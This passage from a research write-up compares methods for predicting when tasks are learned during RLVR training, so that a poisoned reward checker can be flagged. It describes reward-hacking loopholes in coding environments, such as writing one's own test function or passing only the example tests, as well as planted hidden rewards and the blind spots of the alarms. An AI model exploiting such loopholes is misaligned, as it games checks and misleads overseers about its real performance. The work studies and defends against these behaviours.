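The wait also depends on what other rewards the model can earn. In another set of runs, the model had to follow explicit writing rules, and the hidden word was "silver". The team varied how it scored rule-following but kept the prompts and the hidden reward the same. The word took 38 steps to reach half of the responses when the model could hardly ever earn the reward for following the rules, and 77 steps when it could steadily improve at following them. The wait roughly doubled even though p0 was the same.

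The hidden rewards in these runs were planted, so they resemble poison more than clean tasks, yet the words spread at roughly the time predicted from their initial frequencies. A developer who measured p0 with the corrupted checker would therefore have seen nothing unusual. The prediction can help against poison only if the developer measures p0 with a trusted checker. A task that rises much sooner than predicted from its pass rate under that checker would then stand out.

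### What zero successes can't rule out

If a model fails 128 attempts in a row, the highest p0 compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the solution of

(1 − p0)^128 = 0.05

which is about 2.3%. The lowest is zero. The measurement therefore gives a shortest plausible wait but no longest one. It could support an alarm for tasks that rise suspiciously early, but it can't rule out a plateau of any length.

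A single success gives only a very rough estimate of p0. One success in 128 attempts is compatible with a p0 between about 0.02% and 4.3%, so if the wait is proportional to 1/p0, the longest plausible wait is about 200 times the shortest. To estimate p0 to within roughly a factor of two, the developer needs about ten successes, which takes about 10,000 attempts on a task with a p0 of 0.1%. For *SimHack*, the researchers made 1,024 attempts at each of 992 coding problems before training, or about a million rollouts, 17 times as many as in their average training run.

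More attempts would still not show when such tasks will rise. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, even 256 failures didn't rule out later success. The mix of training problems also matters. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), a model trained only on hard problems steadily solved more of the problems it had never solved before training, but training on the full dataset did not bring the same gain.

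Importance sampling can estimate very small rates with fewer attempts. The developer starts the model's reasoning with words that make a rare behaviour more likely, then gives each success less weight the less likely the model was to write those words itself. In *reward hacking indicators*, the non-profit research group EleutherAI tried this on cheating at coding problems, using supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. At the first checkpoint, the estimate was about 3 in a billion, while direct sampling found about 3 in 10,000. Most early cheating came from innocent-looking reasoning, which the chosen opening words missed.

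If the estimate of p0 were 100,000 times too low, the predicted wait could be too long by the same factor. Almost any rise on a clean task would then look suspiciously early, which would cause false alarms.

### A short trial run

A model may learn tasks with the same measured p0 at different speeds, and a brief trial run could help tell those tasks apart. In *Where Groups Split*, Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 512 prompts for six epochs, then gave both the original and trained models four attempts at every prompt in the pool. They gave a high score to prompts that the model almost always failed before the trial training but sometimes passed and sometimes failed afterward.

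To test the score, they divided the pool into thirds by measured p0, split each third into high-scoring and low-scoring halves, and trained on each half separately. In the hardest third of the mathematics pool, the two halves started with the same average measured pass rate. When the model trained on the high-scoring half, 47.1% of groups had both passes and fails, compared with 28.6% for the low-scoring half.

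Four attempts measure a prompt's pass rate only crudely, however, so the high-scoring prompts may have had higher true pass rates from the start. The trial run would still be useful in that case, because it adds information about each prompt and, including the extra attempts, used only 14.7% as many rollouts as the main run.

The scores don't transfer very well between models. When Ellison and colleagues used scores from a 1.7-billion-parameter model to choose prompts for a 4-billion-parameter one, accuracy improved just over half as much as it did with fresh scores. A developer who wanted to predict onsets from trial runs would probably have to repeat the runs for every new model or recipe. Nobody has tested whether trial runs would reduce false alarms.

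### Treating learning as an event

Statisticians use time-to-event models to study waits that may not have ended when the data stop, such as how long patients survive after treatment. Here the event is a task's onset, the first visit at which its reward passes one half. The hazard, h(t), is the chance that onset happens at visit t if it hasn't happened before. A task whose reward hasn't passed one half when training ends is censored, meaning we know only that its onset comes after the last visit. Leaving out censored tasks would make the predicted waits too short, because these are the slowest tasks.

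*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a model of this kind to study how long AI agents wait before taking an action that ends a 20-step episode. In its notation, the hazard for case i is

log(h_i(t) / (1 − h_i(t))) = α_t + β · x_i

The term α_t changes over time but is the same for every case, while x_i describes the individual case. For an RLVR task, x_i could include the log of the measured p0, the task type and the model's progress on related tasks.

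Some tasks may never be learnable, and Bae and colleagues put prompts with a pass rate of exactly zero in a category of their own. Let c_i be the chance that a task like task i can never be learned. A task that rises at visit t then contributes this term to the likelihood:

(1 − c_i) · h_i(t) · [1 − h_i(1)] · … · [1 − h_i(t − 1)]

A task that is still low after n visits contributes

c_i + (1 − c_i) · [1 − h_i(1)] · … · [1 − h_i(n)]

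The likelihood of the whole log is the product of these terms over all the tasks. The developer fits the model by choosing the α, β and c that maximize this product.

The second expression is the predicted chance that a clean task of this kind would still be low after n visits. Instead of using a fixed limit in a plateau alarm, the developer can flag a task when that chance falls below a chosen level, say 1%. The table gives three invented examples with a constant hazard.

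| Chance of rising at each visit | Share never learnable | Chance of still being low after 20 visits | Visits before a 1% alarm fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 1.2% | 21 |
| 2% | 0% | 67% | 228 |
| 2% | 5% | 68% | Never |

A fixed limit of 30 visits would flag more than half of the clean tasks in the second row. The time-to-event model waits much longer before flagging these tasks, but still flags stalled easy tasks after 21 visits. In the third row, 5% of clean tasks never rise, so no plateau is long enough to trigger an alarm at the 1% level. This avoids false alarms but also prevents the alarm from detecting a poisoned checker that keeps such a task at zero.

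The model can also allow for heavy tails. Suppose that tasks with the same measured p0 have different hazards, and that these hazards follow a gamma distribution with shape b. The chance of still being low after t visits is then approximately

(r / (r + t))^b

where r sets the time scale. For large t this falls as t^(−b), the same power law that the spread of initial pass rates could produce. The developer therefore doesn't have to assume that long plateaus become exponentially rare.

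The model can't distinguish slow tasks from impossible ones in a short log, such as the one from Chakma and colleagues.

Clean tasks also often rise together. The likelihood above multiplies the terms for different tasks, which assumes they are independent given α_t and x_i. When a model learns a skill that many tasks share, as in BouncingSim, a developer can fit a large α_t to that step afterwards but couldn't have predicted its value. Fitting a large α_t could also hide a jump caused by a corrupted checker that many tasks share.

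### First success, then mastery

Modeling the first success and the later rise as separate events may work better. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems that it almost never solved. Reward raised the solve rate on a problem only after the model had solved it at least once. In other studies, including the software runs of Decugis and colleagues, models made progress on tasks without practicing them directly, so the hazard of a first success should probably also depend on progress on other tasks in the pool.

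No known study has fitted a time-to-event model to RLVR learning times. Zhu and colleagues collect data in nearly the right format for one, recording the time to each prompt's first success and treating it as infinite if none occurs. However, they use these times to compare training runs, not to predict how long a prompt will take.

The closest existing method to such a baseline is one for choosing which prompts to train on. In *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models*, Mao, Qu and colleagues (2026) place each prompt in one of three states, according to whether none, some or all of the attempts at it pass. They estimate the chance of moving from one state to another by counting the moves so far, starting the count for every possible move at one.

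After 28 visits with no success, a prompt's counts would be 28 for staying unsolved, 1 for becoming partly solved and 1 for becoming fully solved, so the predicted chance of a jump straight to full success at the next visit is 1 in 30. This calculation leaves out the fading of old counts, which would keep the chance higher. A jump would therefore be unusual but not alarming, whereas an alarm based on the prompt's own history could put it dozens of standard deviations above the mean. Mao and colleagues used the predictions to select partly solved prompts and did not try them as an alarm.

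Some methods that predict pass rates would not help. In *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025) keep a running estimate of each prompt's pass rate and update it from the latest rewards. These estimates ranked prompts by difficulty well enough to match the performance of *DAPO*-style filtering with only 21% of the rollouts. But during a plateau, the estimate stays near zero and does not predict when the plateau will end. An alarm that compared new rewards with this estimate would have much the same problem as the own-history alarm.

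### Repeating the run

A developer could also train several times on tasks known to be clean and see how much each onset varies. If n clean runs are interchangeable with the next one, the chance that a clean task's next onset falls outside the range of the previous n is at most

2 / (n + 1)

With five earlier runs, this chance is one in three. The developer would need 199 earlier runs to reduce it to 1%. The larger model in *SimHack* took about 49 GPU-hours per run, so 199 runs of that size would take nearly 10,000 GPU-hours.

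*SimHack* is an attempt to avoid this cost by simulating the runs. It predicts the step at which at least half of a model's rollouts involve reward hacking. The data come from 325 training runs with 33 recipes, which produced more than 19.3 million rollouts and took about 9,000 GPU-hours. All the runs used LeetCode programming problems with one of two deliberate loopholes. In one, the model could write its own test function and have the checker run it. In the other, it could earn the full reward by passing only the example tests shown in the prompt.

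The simulator doesn't generate any text. For each prompt, it keeps track of the probabilities of three outcomes: a correct solution, a hack, and anything else. It starts from the initial model's measured probabilities and adds an offset to the logits for correct solutions and hacks. At each simulated step, it draws random outcomes for the prompts in the batch and weights them by their rewards relative to the other rollouts on the same prompt, much as GRPO does. In its simplest form, the update for each prompt and outcome is

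new offset = old offset + learning rate × (A × old offset + b)

The numbers A and b depend on outcomes across the whole batch. A strengthens or weakens existing changes, and b adds new ones. Each outcome on one prompt can affect every other prompt, with a strength learned from real runs, so a hack on one problem can make hacks on others more likely. The full version also smooths the updates over several steps.

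For the main test, the researchers fitted the simulator to 10 runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. They then simulated eight recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model 100 times each, without using any training runs of that model. The recipes varied the order of the prompts, the number of rollouts and the learning rate. The researchers also trained the larger model 10 times with each recipe, using different random seeds. They repeatedly split each recipe's 10 runs in half, used one half to predict the other, and compared that prediction with the simulator's.

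| Measure | *SimHack* | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Penalty for errors in the 20th percentile of onsets | 7.9% | 8.3% |

The simulator could beat real runs because it could use 100 simulations, while the median of five real runs is noisy. Two sets of five runs with the same recipe had median onsets that differed by chance by about a quarter on average, and by 45% for the recipe that left the prompts most prone to hacking until last.

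The recipe with a lower learning rate, one of the eight, makes both methods look more accurate than they are. Both had an error of exactly zero on it, probably because no run reached the threshold. When that happens, the study records the final step as the onset, whereas a time-to-event model would treat the run as censored. Without this recipe, the average errors are 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the real runs.

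### Why the starting rate doesn't fix the onset

*SimHack* also found that a model with a higher initial hacking rate could take much longer to reach the threshold than one with a lower rate. Even with the same initial model, when hacking began depended on the order of the prompts, the number of rollouts and the learning rate. *SimHack* used the simulator to choose four prompt orders that were expected to delay hacking. In real runs, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four ordinary ones.

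The results for "Tuesday" and "midnight" are consistent with this because those runs used the same model, prompt and recipe and changed only the rewarded word. The initial rate is probably more useful for ranking tasks within one run than for predicting the step at which a task will rise in a different run. Reordering the prompts could make an old prediction wrong by a factor of two, even if the tasks stayed the same.

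### Could the simulator predict honest learning?

*SimHack* simulates training to predict hacking, and its use as a baseline for clean tasks is untested. The simulator could plausibly be extended to predict when a model will learn to solve a task legitimately, because it already tracks correct solutions. A developer could fit it to clean runs, simulate the new run many times, and flag a task if its actual rise began earlier or later than in nearly all the simulations.

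The published test covers the onset for a whole run, where averaging over many prompts removes much of the noise. Onsets for single tasks would be harder to predict. The simulator also needs reference runs on the same pool of prompts, so it couldn't predict onsets in a new environment until the developer had trained on it. If that environment was poisoned, the reference runs would include the effects of the poison, and the simulator's predictions of normal learning would include them too.

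Tasks with no measured successes are also a problem for the simulator, because the logit of zero is undefined. The researchers replace zero with a small positive probability. For a clean task on a long plateau, the predicted onset could depend heavily on the value they choose.

Computing power is less of an obstacle. Ten runs of the small model took about 133 GPU-hours, which is less than three runs of the large one took, and the simulations need hardly any.

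### Signs of progress before the jump

If a measurement inside the model changed before every sudden improvement on a clean task, a developer could treat sudden improvements without that earlier change as more suspicious. The best evidence for such a measurement comes from grokking in small supervised models.

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measures whether the order of training updates matters. Take two random batches, A and B. Starting from the same weights, update the model on A and then B, and separately on B and then A. The commutator defect compares the two final sets of weights, θ_AB and θ_BA:

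‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖η g_A‖ · ‖η g_B‖)

Here g_A and g_B are the gradients on the two batches and η is the step size. The defect is zero if the order of the updates makes no difference, and large if the loss surface curves so that one update changes the effect of the other.

Xu trained small transformers on two tasks: translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and working out how deeply nested each bracket in a sequence was. An alarm went off when the defect was above 20 and also more than ten times its early level. On the command task, 12 of 13 runs eventually reached 98% accuracy on unseen examples, and the alarm went off before that point in 11 of them. On the bracket task, it did so in all 15 runs that reached 98%.

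Xu also found evidence that the defect contributes to the jump. Changes to training that increased the defect made the jump happen about 32% earlier on the command task and 50% earlier on the bracket task, but made no difference in earlier experiments on modular arithmetic. Blocking the related part of the updates delayed or prevented the jump in all three kinds of task.

The warning came well before the jump, but the published formula for the lead time doesn't work for the slowest runs. For commands, the fitted lead is

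0.149 × (step of the jump)^1.18

For a jump at step 1,700, this gives a lead of about 970 steps. For a jump at step 115,000, the slowest in the experiment, it gives about 140,000 steps, which would put the warning before training began. Only 2 of the 29 runs never made the jump, so the experiments also provide little evidence about how often the defect rises when no jump follows.

A more basic problem with using the defect in RLVR is that it can be undefined for a hard task. Supervised training avoids this because the model gets a gradient from every batch, even while its accuracy on unseen examples is flat. Under GRPO, if every rollout on a task fails, the gradient from that task is zero, and the formula divides zero by zero. A developer could calculate the defect from the whole training batch instead, but the result would show only that something in the model was changing, not which of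 thousands of tasks was about to rise.

### Warnings from the model's own answers

Signals from a task's own rollouts, such as early uncertainty in failed answers, avoid that last problem. Zhu and colleagues also tested whether early uncertainty could predict a whole run's progress. They continued training from the same checkpoint twice, changing only the random sampling.

The continuation with more early uncertainty gained a first success on 120 training prompts, compared with 118 for the other, but it also lost success on more prompts (116 compared with 103). Early uncertainty may help identify individual prompts, but these counts are weak evidence that it predicts overall progress.

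The trend in EleutherAI's estimates predicted cheating better than their size did. Cheating later exceeded 10% in 6 of 16 cases. The trend over the first two checkpoints separated these from the other 10 with an AUROC of 0.90, and the trend over the first three separated them perfectly. However, 8 of those 10 came from control models trained on unrelated data, which made the two groups much easier to tell apart than honest and corrupted tasks in the same run would be. A similar trend for correct solutions might predict honest jumps, but nobody has tried this during reinforcement learning.

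### Comparing the baselines

None of these baselines has a measured false-positive rate as a poison alarm in RLVR. The middle columns are therefore expectations based on how each method works.

| Baseline | Data needed | False alarms it should remove | False alarms it leaves | What has been tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial pass rate | Many attempts per task before training, marked by a trusted checker | Late rises on tasks with a small but measurable p0 | Long plateaus after no measured successes; early rises through transfer | Onset of planted words, in one run per word |
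| Short trial run | About 15% more rollouts, repeated for each recipe | Rises that begin soon after the trial | Rises that need much longer training | Choosing prompts |
| Time-to-event model | Onsets and unfinished plateaus from many clean tasks | Plateaus of normal length for the task's difficulty | Sudden jumps that many tasks share | No use on RLVR learning times |
| Repeated clean runs | About 200 runs for a 1% rate | Differences due to chance | Differences due to a new model, recipe or mix of tasks | Onset of hacking, with five runs per prediction |
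| Simulator | About 10 cheap clean runs on the same prompts, plus initial pass rates | Differences due to chance, prompt order or learning rate | Rises on new prompts or through skills absent from the reference runs | Onset of hacking |
| Early-warning measures | Extra gradient calculations or repeated sampling during training | Jumps that follow a recognisable warning | Honest jumps without a warning | Grokking and cheating in supervised training; a ten-step RLVR run |
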